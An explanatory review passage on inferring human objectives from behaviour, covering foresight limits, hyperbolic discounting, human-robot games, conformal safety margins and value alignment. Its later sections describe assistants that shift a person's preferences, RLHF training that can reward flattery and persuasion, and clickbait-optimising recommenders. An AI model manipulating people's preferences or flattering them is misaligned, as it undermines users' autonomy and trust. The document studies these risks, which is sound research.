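One second before the end, k is 0.91, and a tenth of a second before the end it is 5. An observer who fits a cost of the form qx² + u² to each short window infers q = k², which rises from 0.83 to 25. The person's objective is the same throughout, but they seem to care thirty times more about distance as the deadline approaches.

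The value function in this example depends on the time left as well as the position. The CLF method looks for a function of the state alone, so it can represent this one only if the observer includes the time left in the state. A more flexible alternative is to let the reward change from step to step, as *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does for tasks of fixed length. Even more rewards can then explain the same behaviour, and the paper uses sparsity and rank priors to choose among them.

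People also change between attempts. The jumpers landed perfectly in 56% of their first set of jumps to each target and in 66% of their second. Pooling the two sets treats a person who is improving as one who follows a fixed policy with random errors. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods kept the policy fixed even when they modelled people's mistakes, and studies how to infer the reward of someone who is still learning.

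Some activities have no single target to converge to. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rusu, Praturu and colleagues, 2026) studied the paths of 26 museum visitors through a room with 13 exhibits. ("Hyperbolic" refers to the geometry of the reward function, not to discounting.) Every path began and ended at the exit. If the state is the visitor's position and the target is the exit, a behaviourally stable policy predicts that a visitor who starts at the exit will never enter the room. Dividing the visit into movements between exhibits would give each part its own target, as Tesfazgi and colleagues propose for complex tasks, but the observer would then have to predict which exhibit comes next.

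### Looking only a few steps ahead

Standard IRL assumes that people add up the rewards of all future steps. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which people planned less far ahead under time pressure and stopped considering a sequence of moves when it began with a large loss.

Limited foresight can make behaviour unstable. In the doubling system with cost x² + u² and no discounting, someone who counts only the current step's cost does nothing, and the distance from the target doubles at every step. Counting two steps keeps the distance constant, and counting three steps halves it each time. A person who counts three steps near the target, but panics and counts only one when far from it, will recover from small errors and lose control after large ones.

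Kim and colleagues built varying foresight into AIRL, the adversarial IRL method. They trained several policies on one shared reward, each using the sum of rewards over a different number of steps plus a learned estimate of the rewards after that. Another model sets the weight of each policy in each state.

They used recordings of two computer tasks. In one, 52 people guided a pedestrian across roads within 30 seconds, and in the other, 47 people overtook cars on a three-lane highway. The test measured how often each model's most probable action was the one the person took, in road layouts or traffic scenarios that the models had not seen in training:

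| Model | Pedestrian | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AIRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed depth of foresight | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Mix of depths, fixed within each attempt | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mix of depths, varying with the state | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Behaviour cloning | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Letting foresight vary with the state improved accuracy on both tasks. A single fixed depth of foresight gave most of the gain for pedestrians but less than a third of it on the highway. The new models also leave out the shaping term that standard AIRL learns, so some of the gain may not come from foresight.

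Behaviour cloning predicted individual actions better than any model that learns a reward, and on the highway a simple rule based on the time to a collision did too. When the models ran on their own, the one with varying foresight came closest to people's actual success rates, but for pedestrians its error still averaged 18 percentage points per person. People in these tasks sometimes collided or ran out of time or fuel, which a model that assumes success can't predict.

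The better model of planning didn't change the inferred reward much. The rewards from standard AIRL and the new method had an average correlation of about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 on the highway. These correlations were only slightly lower than those between two training runs of the new method. This comparison covers states that people visited and doesn't show whether the two rewards would rank all policies in the same order.

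It is also unclear how closely the inferred depth matches people's real foresight. The depth inferred for more anxious pedestrians varied less between states, but this correlation was no longer statistically significant once Kim and colleagues controlled for the task score. On the highway, the estimated change in depth near another car was poorly reproducible between training runs. Kim and colleagues suggest testing the measure by putting the same people under time pressure.

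### When plans change with time

With exponential discounting, the relative weight of two future days depends only on the gap between them. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) contrasts this with *hyperbolic discounting*, which gives a reward t days away the weight 1/(1 + kt). Suppose k = 0.2 and someone can have $1 on one day or $1.10 on the next. If the first day is today, they take the $1, because the later payment is worth only $0.92 to them. If the first day is a year away, they prefer to wait for the $1.10. They will change their mind once the first payment is less than five days away, even though they have learned nothing new.

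A simpler version, *quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, shows why this breaks the idea of a single value function. Suppose a person counts every future day half as much as today. Clearing out the garden shed costs them 6 in effort on the day and brings a benefit of 8 the day after. Clearing it today is worth

−6 + 0.5 × 8 = −2

while clearing it tomorrow is worth

0.5 × (−6) + 0.5 × 8 = 1

They plan to reach the target tomorrow, but the same calculation gives −2 again the next day, so they keep putting it off and never reach it.

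A single value function requires a future plan's value today to equal its value when the time comes, multiplied by a discount factor. Here, the person today values clearing the shed tomorrow at 1, but values it at −2 when tomorrow comes, and no positive discount factor can turn −2 into 1.

An observer who assumes exponential discounting sees that the person never clears the shed and concludes that they don't think clearing it is worth the effort. That conclusion correctly predicts the person's daily behaviour. But the observer would wrongly predict that the person would refuse a binding agreement to clear the shed tomorrow.

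One way to model such people is to treat the person on each day as a separate player in a game. A policy is an *equilibrium* if no player would gain by departing from it on their own day, given that all later players follow it. In the example, never clearing the shed is an equilibrium, because clearing it today is worth −2 and leaving it is worth 0. Always clearing it is not an equilibrium, because today's player would rather leave it to tomorrow's player. *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (2026) studies when equilibria exist, and how to compute them, if players choose with some randomness.

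Another option is to fix the discount weights on the first day and let the policy depend on how much time has passed. *Decoupling Time and Risk* takes this approach and reports faster learning and more reward than an earlier method that used hyperbolic discounting but ignored elapsed time. Both papers address the forward problem. An observer would still have to infer from behaviour how the person discounts, whether they foresee their own changes of mind, and what they want.

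This matters little for a reach that takes 0.7 seconds. At k = 0.2 per day, discounting changes the weight of a cost by less than two parts in a million over that time, so a single value function describes the reach reasonably well. In a rehabilitation programme, the same person might reach almost optimally during each exercise and still put off the next session day after day.

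## What can be guaranteed when the person and the machine react to each other?

A robot that helps someone reach for a cup changes the system the person is controlling, so the person may move differently. Recordings of the person reaching alone don't show how the movement will change. An observer who has inferred the person's objective can still predict the assisted reach, but only by assuming that the person keeps the same objective and adjusts to the help.

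### When a machine helps

Suppose the reaching hand follows dx/dt = x + u, the person applies u = −3x, and a machine adds −x. The machine cancels the drift away from the cup, so the hand now moves as dx/dt = u. An observer who has copied the person's policy predicts dx/dt = −3x, with the distance decaying at rate 3. An observer who has inferred the cost 3x² + u² solves the forward problem again with a = 0 and gets k = √3, a decay rate of about 1.73.

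A hand that starts 10 cm from the cup would be 1.4 cm away after one second without help. With help, the first observer predicts 0.5 cm and the second predicts 1.8 cm. The second observer expects help to slow the reach because the person uses it mainly to save effort, reducing the integral of u² by about 60%.

This is a good reason to infer an objective instead of copying a policy, but only if the person re-optimises. Someone who hasn't noticed the help may keep using u = −3x, and then the copied policy gives the right answer. The inferred objective also has to be the right one. The cost 135x⁴ + u⁴ explains the unaided reach equally well, but predicts a rate of 2.59 with the machine's help.

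### Treating the pair as a game

If the machine, like the person, chooses its policy to minimise a cost, each one's best policy depends on the other's, so the two are playing a game. In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither can lower its cost by changing only its own policy.

Let the hand move as dx/dt = x + u + v, where v is the machine's action. The person's cost is 3x² + u² and the machine's is 3x² + v². If the machine uses v = −mx, the person faces the old problem with a = 1 − m, so their best gain is

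k = (1 − m) + √((1 − m)² + 3)

The same formula, with k and m exchanged, gives the machine's best m. Both equations hold when k and m are both about 1.39, and the distance then decays at a rate of 1.77.

An observer who overlooked the machine would assume a = 1 and infer q = k² − 2k, or about −0.85, as if the person enjoyed being away from the cup. Including the machine's policy in the dynamics would give the correct value, q = 3.

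In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, one player, the leader, commits to a policy first, anticipating how the other, the follower, will respond. If the machine leads in this example, its best policy is v = 0.46x, which pushes the hand slightly away from the cup. The person then corrects with k = 3.72, and the machine's cost is about half its value in the Nash equilibrium. The person's cost is higher than it would be without the machine. The cost function of a machine meant to help therefore needs to include the person's effort.

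*Toward Adaptive Cooperation* (2024) explains why it is difficult to choose the machine's cost function in shared control, where a person and a machine steer the same system. Engineers need to know both players' cost functions to calculate the equilibrium, and the one they should give the machine depends on the person's.

### Estimating a partner's objective during the task

In an *inverse differential game*, an observer infers the players' costs from their joint behaviour. For each candidate cost, the observer solves the game to predict what the person would do in equilibrium, then compares the prediction with what the person did.

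*Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* (Hafs, Farr and colleagues, 2026) used this method in a robot attached to the wrist. Participants bent their wrists up and down to follow a moving target, while the robot carried a 1 kg load and helped them. The model of the person penalizes position error, velocity error and effort over the next 1.5 seconds. Because the weight on effort is fixed at 1, the weight on position error measures how much accuracy matters to the person compared with effort. The robot re-estimated the weights from the last quarter of a second of data and updated its own policy 100 times a second. It already had the target's path, so it had to infer how much the person cared about following it, but not where they wanted to go.

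In a test with 10 people, the inferred weight on position error levelled off within about 15 seconds while they followed the target, and dropped close to zero when they relaxed. In a second group of 20, differences between people accounted for 74% of the variation in this weight, and differences between trials accounted for the rest.

The same 20 people then worked with four levels of assistance. As the robot put more weight on sparing the person's effort, the inferred weight on position error fell, although it did not differ significantly between the two lowest levels. The calculation already accounts for the robot's policy, so the inferred weight should have stayed the same if people had a fixed objective and adjusted optimally to each level of assistance. Failing to notice the help doesn't obviously explain the fall, because it can raise the inferred weight. In the reaching example, somebody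 who kept using u = −3x despite the help would appear to have q = 9 instead of 3. The participants seem to have reduced their effort more than a fixed objective predicts, unless the model of the person is wrong in some other way.

*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* lets the person's reward function change at random over time as they learn what the robot can do, instead of assuming a fixed objective.

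The predicted wrist torque was also off by about 0.3 newton metres on average, mostly because the model underestimated the torque people applied. Hafs and colleagues suspect that the cause is random variation in people's movements, which their model leaves out. *Inverse Linear-Quadratic Gaussian Differential Games* (2025) estimates the size of this kind of variation together with the players' cost functions.

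### Do people adapt as the games predict?

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, tested whether people re-optimise by giving them a known cost. They ran three online experiments, each with 20 different people. Participants moved a cursor to make a bar as short as possible. The bar's height depended on the cursor position h and a number m, which the machine chose and the participants couldn't see. The machine's own cost was h² − hm + m²/2, so its best response to any h was m = h.

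In one experiment, the machine moved m towards its best response at seven different speeds. At the slowest setting, m stayed at −0.2. A person's best response to that is also −0.2, and this pair is the Nash equilibrium. At the fastest setting, m followed the cursor immediately. Moving the cursor therefore also moved m, which effectively made participants leaders, and their best position was 0.2. As the machine became faster, participants' typical actions shifted from the Nash equilibrium to the Stackelberg equilibrium. *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (2024) uses the same two equilibria to predict how the machine's speed affects the outcome.

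The cost functions imply these costs for the possible outcomes:

| Outcome | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg equilibrium, person leads | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Each correctly anticipates the other's response | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

In another experiment, the machine estimated how participants responded to changes in m and chose the best policy given that response. Over ten rounds, its policy moved significantly towards the one in the table's third row, but people's actions did not shift significantly.

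In the remaining experiment, the machine used policies of the form m = Lh. It tried two slightly different values of L, compared its own cost under each, and moved L in the better direction. When L is 5/11, the person's cost is lowest at cursor position 0, which is also where the machine's cost is lowest. After ten rounds, participants' actions had moved close to this point and the machine's cost was not significantly above its minimum. The machine could steer participants without estimating their objective because they responded well to the costs they faced.

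These results support the assumption that people re-optimise, at least when they can watch their cost on a screen and have 20 to 40 seconds to explore. People don't have such a display in everyday movements like reaching for a cup. Each experiment also had only 20 people, so finding no difference from the prediction is fairly weak evidence that the prediction is exact.

People may also behave differently with a partner than alone. In *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009) tested people on a movement version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players would do better by cooperating. Two people playing together mostly settled on Nash solutions, but people who played both roles, one with each hand, found the cooperative solution.

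### When two stable partners become unstable

Two policies that are stable alone can be unstable together. In the system where the distance from the target doubles at every step without control, a person who uses u = −1.6x reduces the distance to 40% of its previous value at each step, and so does a machine with the same policy. If both act, they multiply the state by 2 − 1.6 − 1.6 = −1.2, so it jumps to the other side of the target and ends up 20% further away at every step. The pair is stable only if the two gains (1.6 each here) add up to between 1 and 3.

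Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden point out in *The Stability of Human/Machine Learning Dynamics* that if a single learner's process settles at a stable point, that point is locally optimal. There is no similar guarantee when each learner's objective depends on what the others choose.

Suppose the person and the machine who share the reaching hand each put a weight of 0.5 on squared distance instead of 3. Alone, either would use a gain of 2.22. If each instead chooses the best policy assuming the other will keep using that gain, both gains drop to 0.19. The hand then drifts away from the cup, because it reaches the cup only if the gains add up to more than 1. If each then responds to the other's weak correction, both gains jump to 1.89. They keep alternating between too little correction and more than the task needs.

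*Deep mechanism design*, a paper on using machine learning to design social and economic policies, compares this problem to two pedestrians who keep stepping aside in the same direction. It describes a remedy in which the players adapt quickly to a policy that changes slowly.

If the person and the machine take turns to adapt, the gains settle at an unequal split. The game has three Nash equilibria in which each player's gain is fixed. In one, both gains are 0.86. In the other two, one player has a gain of 1.71 and the other 0.29. Near the equal split, each player responds to a small change in the other's gain by changing its own about 1.2 times as much, so small departures from it grow. Near either unequal equilibrium, the product of the two responses is 0.5, so small departures shrink.

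All three equilibria bring the hand to the cup, but even an observer who knew both objectives exactly couldn't tell from the objectives alone whether a patient would do most of the work or hardly any.

For the wrist robot, Hafs and colleagues checked stability in simulation. They set the robot's weights on error far below the limits they found there, and capped its torque at 2 newton metres.

### Forecasts that lose confidence

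A robot that only has to keep out of someone's way can use a forecast of what that person will do without relying on it completely. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac et al., 2018) describes a robot whose plans depend on how well its model has been predicting the person.

Under Boltzmann rationality, the parameter β can represent this confidence. In the earlier example of two cups, a person with β = 5 picks the better cup 99.3% of the time, and a person with β = 0 picks at random. If the robot initially assigns 90% probability to β = 5 and 10% to β = 0, it forecasts a 94% chance that the person will pick the better cup. If the person then picks the other cup, Bayes' rule raises the probability of β = 0 to 89%, and the forecast for the next choice falls to 55%, so the robot now has to allow for either choice.

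*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) uses specialised computation to speed up this kind of inference.

A planner can use such forecasts to keep the probability of a collision below a chosen limit, such as 1%. But that probability comes from the model, so it is correct only if some value of β describes the person and the prior is reasonable. When confidence is low, the model treats the person as acting at random, but the person may instead be pursuing a goal the model leaves out. Even with β = 0, ten consecutive moves towards such a goal have a probability of only about 0.1% if there are two possible moves each time. This is below the 1% limit, so the robot would at first ignore the path the person is actually going to take.

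### Planning for everything the person could do

A more cautious planner avoids the *reachable set*, which contains every place the person could get to in the time available. A robot that stays out of this set can't collide with the person, as long as the person's physical limits are as assumed. The planner doesn't need an objective or a demonstrator model.

The disadvantage is that the set grows quickly. A person who can move at 2 metres per second could be anywhere within 3 metres after 1.5 seconds, and a robot that kept out of that circle couldn't hand them a cup. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, consider it overly conservative to enforce safety for all permissible movements.

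Knowing a particular person's limits would make the set smaller, but behaviour alone may not reveal them. Someone who never lifts their arm above the shoulder may be unable to, or may have had no reason to. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with simulated robots that carry an object in pairs. One robot has an unknown limit, such as how far or how fast a joint can turn. A helper watches it work with a partner, then takes the partner's place on a new task.

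For each possible limit, the helper calculates how probable the actions of both robots would be if they were boundedly rational and shared the same goal. The healthy robot's actions provide information about its partner's limits because it has to compensate for what its partner can't do. With two fixed robot arms, including the healthy robot's actions roughly halved the error in the inferred limits.

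The inferred limits were nearly as useful as the true ones on new tasks with obstacles:

| Information about the partner's limits | Rod in two dimensions | Two fixed arms | Two arms on mobile bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 0% | 25.9% |
| Inferred from eight demonstrations | 92.6% | 85.2% | 63.0% |
| True limits | 96.3% | 88.9% | 70.4% |

The helper was given the goals, the dynamics, the model of behaviour and a finite list of possible limits. The method also does not bound the chance of underestimating what a partner can do, the error that would make a smaller reachable set unsafe.

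### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* gives a statistical guarantee for any forecasting method, even if its model of the person is wrong. For example, an engineer takes 99 recordings not used to fit the model, forecasts each movement, and records the greatest distance between the forecast and the actual path as the error. The 90th smallest error becomes the safety radius. If the next movement comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so the movement has at least a 90% chance of staying within that radius of its forecast.

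If the inferred objective is badly wrong, the radius will be large, but the guarantee still holds. However, the guarantee is an average over people, so a method could always be right for nine people out of ten and always wrong for the tenth.

The guarantee assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that the recordings and the new movement are equally likely to have come in any order. This assumption fails when the machine's behaviour changes. Suppose recordings of unaided reaches give a radius of 0.3 cm. If a machine then adds −x and the person re-optimises, the hand will typically be up to 0.5 cm from its forecast position, so most reaches will go outside that radius.

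Some changes come from outside the interaction. Rahaman and Deshmukh (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, measure a quantity such as traffic density, use a generative model to produce synthetic recordings for the observed value, and calculate the radius from those recordings. The result depends on how realistic the recordings are.

### When people react to the safety margin

The radius can change what people do. If a car keeps a greater distance, pedestrians may cross sooner, and the forecast errors would then differ from those the engineer used to calculate the radius.

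Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, run the robot with the current radius, record how others react, calculate a new radius, and repeat until the radius stops changing. They prove that this process converges if the product of two sensitivities is below 1: how much a change in the radius changes behaviour, and how much a change in behaviour changes the radius. After convergence, the usual guarantee holds at the chosen probability.

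In simulations with two vehicles, calibrating once led to no collisions, but the vehicle was so cautious that it reached its goal safely in only 90.5% of runs. Repeated calibration, with the forecasting model retrained each time, raised the success rate to 97.0%, with collisions in 1.5% of runs. With three vehicles that all used calibrated radii, calibrating once made them overconfident, and actual positions fell outside the radius in 40.4% of forecasts, against a target of at most 10%. Repeated calibration with retraining lowered this rate to 7.1%. Without retraining, the rate was 11.0%, and the radii started to change again when Binny and Dixit ran more rounds.

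Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues wanted a guarantee in every round, including those before convergence. They assume a known limit on how much people's movements can change when the machine's plan changes. Let κ be the greatest shift in people's movements, in metres, for each metre by which the radius changes. If q is the radius that the latest recordings would justify, the new radius has to satisfy

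new radius ≥ q + κ × |new radius − old radius|

For example, suppose the old radius is 2 metres, the recordings justify 1 metre, and κ is 0.25. The smallest safe new radius is 1.2 metres, because reducing the radius by 0.8 metres could shift people's movements by 0.2 metres.

In the tests, the guarantee was that at least 90% of runs would be safe, with 95% confidence that the recordings weren't misleading. It requires a starting radius known to be safe and a plan that satisfies the new margin. The 95% applies to each round separately, so it would not be surprising if one radius in 20 rounds were too small. The radius also provably settles down, apart from sampling error, if κ is below 1/3.

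They simulated a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it. When they recalibrated without allowing for the pedestrian's reaction, the share of movements within the radius dropped to nearly zero in the early rounds. When they allowed for the reaction, the share stayed at the 90% target. They also simulated six quadcopters. There κ was 0.6, so the convergence theorem didn't apply, but the radius still shrank from 8 metres to about 1 metre.

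Nobody knows κ for real pedestrians. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating it from data, but the proof requires a true upper limit. Assuming such a limit rules out sudden switches, like a pedestrian who waits for a car at 20 km/h but steps out in front of it at 19 km/h. The method also assumes that the same plan always produces the same distribution of reactions. This may not hold in a rehabilitation programme, where patients are supposed to get stronger, so a radius that was valid in the first week may be wrong by the sixth even if the robot has not changed.

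## Can this be carried over from the goal of a movement to what a person values?

Suppose an assistant runs someone's household. It infers what the resident values from records of how they spend time and money, then uses the result to plan meals, fill the calendar and pay for things. Its makers want a guarantee like the one the CLF method gives for a reaching hand. That guarantee assumes a single target state, known dynamics, a demonstrator who reliably reaches the target, and an objective that stays fixed.

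### The assumptions, one by one

A reach for a cup ends at the cup, but a person's life has no point at which everything is done. The resident cooks, eats, washes up and is hungry again the next day. A Lyapunov function decreases along every trajectory, so no state except the target can recur, which rules out any routine. Engineers can instead prove convergence to a repeating cycle or to a region of acceptable states. But someone must then decide which routines or states are acceptable, because the recordings show only what the resident did.

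Engineers can measure the dynamics of an arm, but the dynamics of a household include whether a quiet weekend leaves the resident rested or lonely, and even the resident may be wrong about that. Someone who turns down an invitation may like being alone, or may wrongly expect to have a bad time. In the hand-reaching example, a mistaken belief about the single number a was enough to distort the inferred cost.

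The assumption of a successful demonstrator fails in a more basic way. An observer can see whether a hand has reached a cup without knowing the cost function. But to tell whether someone is living as they want to, the observer would need to know what that person wants, which is what the observer is trying to infer. A resident who works until ten every night may be living as they want to or may be stuck.

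A person's objective doesn't stay fixed either. People's tastes change as they age and learn, and an assistant that chooses what they eat and who they spend time with can change those tastes further.

### When the person is teaching

People who know that a machine is learning from them have a reason to depart from near-optimal behaviour even if they never make mistakes. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes the situation as a game in which the person and the robot receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the person knows. The robot starts with a probability distribution over θ and updates it as the person acts. It should act on the person's desires without adopting them, so if it learns that the person wants coffee, it should make them coffee.

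In their example, a person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

If θ = 0.49, a person who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. A robot that expects this behaviour learns only that θ is below 0.5. It does best by acting on the average of the remaining possible values of θ, 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead gives up 0.02 by making one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

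Making one of each leads to a total of 51, while making two staples leads to 92(1 − θ) and making two paperclips leads to 92θ. The person should therefore make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. An expert acting alone would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a teacher who steered a robot around a grid with several rewarding places. An expert acting alone went straight to the best place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the others. The teacher visited both high-reward places. Across 500 random reward functions, robots that learned from the teacher went on to collect more reward than those that learned from the expert. They did best when they assumed the teacher's behaviour was moderately noisy. A robot that assumes pure noise learns nothing, and one that assumes perfection can't distinguish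 between the many rewards that share an optimal path.

The near-optimality assumption remains, but it now applies to the task and the teaching together, so the observer has to know whether the person is teaching and how they think the robot learns. If, while making coffee, the resident opens a cupboard to show the assistant where the spare filters are, an observer who assumes efficiency will infer that the resident likes opening the cupboard. A method that requires every demonstration to approach a single target would also misread the teacher's path through the grid.

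Computing the best pair of policies was at first feasible only for very small problems. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computation exponentially by using the fact that the person knows everything relevant. Their method also allows the person to be less than fully rational. But the game still assumes that θ exists, that it never changes and that the person knows what it is.

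### Preferences that change without any help

People give different answers to the same question even over two weeks. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analyzed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions of 60 choices each. Six of the choices came up twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice, and more often when the choice was hard.

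Some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, while others varied without any clear direction. Keswani and colleagues argue that a machine should follow a considered change of mind and ignore the effects of tiredness. But both produce the same record of a changed answer, and Boltzmann rationality treats all such changes as noise. If someone picks the younger patient 30% of the time in the first week and 70% in the second, a model fitted to both weeks describes a person who doesn't care about age.

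Some apparent changes in preference are changes in circumstances. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) gives the example of a kitchen robot that may pass over a cold stove but must keep away from a hot one. The person values safety equally in both cases, but distance from the stove matters only when it is hot. If the state left out the stove's temperature, the person would seem to care about distance on some days and not on others.

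Their method learns a *calibrated feature*, which adjusts the distance according to the rest of the state. When the stove is off, every distance gets the same value. To learn this feature, the robot shows the person two situations and asks in which one it better respects the distance from the stove. It then asks which situations the person prefers overall, to learn how much they value safety compared with speed. In simulations of a robot arm, the method matched the accuracy of earlier methods with a tenth as many questions about overall preferences. In a study with 12 people, participants taught the robot their own preferences.

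For the household assistant, this could explain why a tidy resident leaves the dishes during exam week. But the method assumes that there is a list of features people can judge one at a time, and that the underlying preference stays the same.

### Preferences that the assistant changes

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption of a fixed objective. In its model, θ describes the person's current state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and moods, and each θ has its own reward function. The machine's action affects the next state of the world and the next θ. A situation is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best under the reward function of every θ that could come about.

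Suppose the household assistant decides each evening whether to order a takeaway. The resident rates a takeaway at −2 when used to cooking and at 1 when used to takeaways, and rates an evening without one at 0 in both cases. After a takeaway, the resident is used to takeaways the next evening, and after an evening without one, the resident is used to cooking. The table shows what the assistant would do over ten evenings under each of the eight notions of alignment that Carroll and colleagues compare.

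| Notion of alignment | Taste used to rate the evenings | Takeaways if the resident starts with the cooking taste | Takeaways if the resident starts with the takeaway taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The taste on each evening | Every evening | Every evening |
| Final reward | The taste at the end | Every evening | Every evening |
| Initial reward | The taste at the start | None | Every evening |
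| Natural shifts reward | The taste the resident would have had without the assistant | None | First evening only |
| Constrained real-time reward | The taste on each evening, which must develop as it would without the assistant | None | None |
| Myopic reward | The taste on each evening, ignoring later evenings | None | Every evening |
| Privileged reward | One taste that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Depends on the designer |
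| ParetoUD | Every possible taste, none of which may rate the result below inaction | None | None |

Under real-time reward, the assistant accepts −2 on the first evening to collect 1 on each of the other nine. It does so only if it plans at least four evenings ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for two tastes and a change that can't be undone. An assistant that plans far enough ahead will bring about the change if the person can get a higher average reward after it, judged by their new tastes, than they ever could before it, judged by their old ones.

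Shortening the horizon doesn't always help. A recommender system that optimizes only one step ahead will recommend clickbait, which gets a click now but reduces the user's trust later.

An assistant that maximizes initial reward gains nothing by making the resident easier to please, but it keeps a resident who starts with the takeaway taste on takeaways for good. It can also push people away from the preferences they started with. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. The assistant makes him a poet and keeps him miserable because it still serves his initial ambition.

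When a machine infers an objective from old recordings and then optimises it, standard IRL is closest to initial reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's ratings of their answers, is closer to final reward. People rate an answer after reading it, so training can reward flattery and persuasion.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight notions either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. We can't tell from the numbers alone which influence is unwanted. If we replace the takeaway with a daily walk that the resident dreads at first and then enjoys, the table stays the same, but many people would now welcome the influence. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the machine knows every reward function a person could have and how each action changes the one they have. The problem remains even under this assumption,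 and it would be harder if the machine had to learn these things.

### Later replies

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. They think that influence on preferences is unavoidable and often good, as in education, so the task is to govern it. Their proposal is to maximise an estimate of the person's well-being over time, subject to limits on how the machine may change the person. One limit applies to the conflict between a person's layers of preference, from momentary wants to lasting values. If D measures this conflict at each step, the policy has to satisfy

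D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + … ≤ ε

where ε is the conflict that the designers are willing to tolerate. Another limit applies to how much the person would regret the outcome, judged by their preferences at the end.

On its own, the limit on regret has the same weakness as final reward, because after ten evenings of takeaways the resident has no regrets. Kanwal and Tran therefore also want protection against manipulation. Their proposal is only a sketch, though, and nobody can yet measure D or say what ε should be.

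Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model what happens if an assistant keeps reflecting someone's past values back at them. Let V be the person's values, M the assistant's model of them, and E the values that would suit the person's circumstances. Then

dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M)

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, w is how fast the person learns from experience, and λ is how fast the assistant updates its model.

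If E stays still, both V and M converge to it, so the system is behaviourally stable. Now let E move at a steady speed v. Once everything moves at that speed, the second equation puts M behind V by v/λ, and the first then puts V behind E by

(v/w)(1 + α/λ)

With the simulations' default values, w = 0.05 and α = λ = 0.1, the person lags by 40v, compared with 20v without the assistant. The assistant's model is only 10v behind the person, so it seems accurate even though the assistant doubles the person's lag. If the assistant updated its model ten times as fast, the person's lag would fall to 22v.

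Tomašev and colleagues assumed the strength of this pull rather than measuring it in people. They also assumed that circumstances determine which values work best, though they don't present this as an ethical claim. Even so, their model shows that a system can provably converge to a fixed target and still follow a moving one badly.

### Are values the same as preferences?

Many philosophers would object to this whole approach because they think choices don't reveal values. Economists call the preferences that explain a person's choices *revealed preferences*. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) questions why such preferences should have any authority over what a machine does, and notes that they give information only about choices people actually face. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces RLHF's use of preferences in place of values to the same economic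 theory.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, point out that preferences mix values with addiction, social pressure and fads. The right help depends on the reason for the behavior, as it does with the person who carries a full cup slowly. A resident who works until ten every night out of ambition would want the assistant to keep the evenings free for work, while one who is afraid of the boss might want help saying no.

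Sometimes a person has no preference to reveal. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a choice between staying in a democracy at the risk of poverty and moving to a rich country without political freedom. A person may find neither option better and yet not consider them equally good. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that behavioural data can't reveal someone's values in such cases. A reward function has to give each option a number, so if people in this position split evenly, an observer will infer that the options are equally good. The observer will then predict that a slightly higher salary abroad would make these people prefer to move, but they may still find neither option better.

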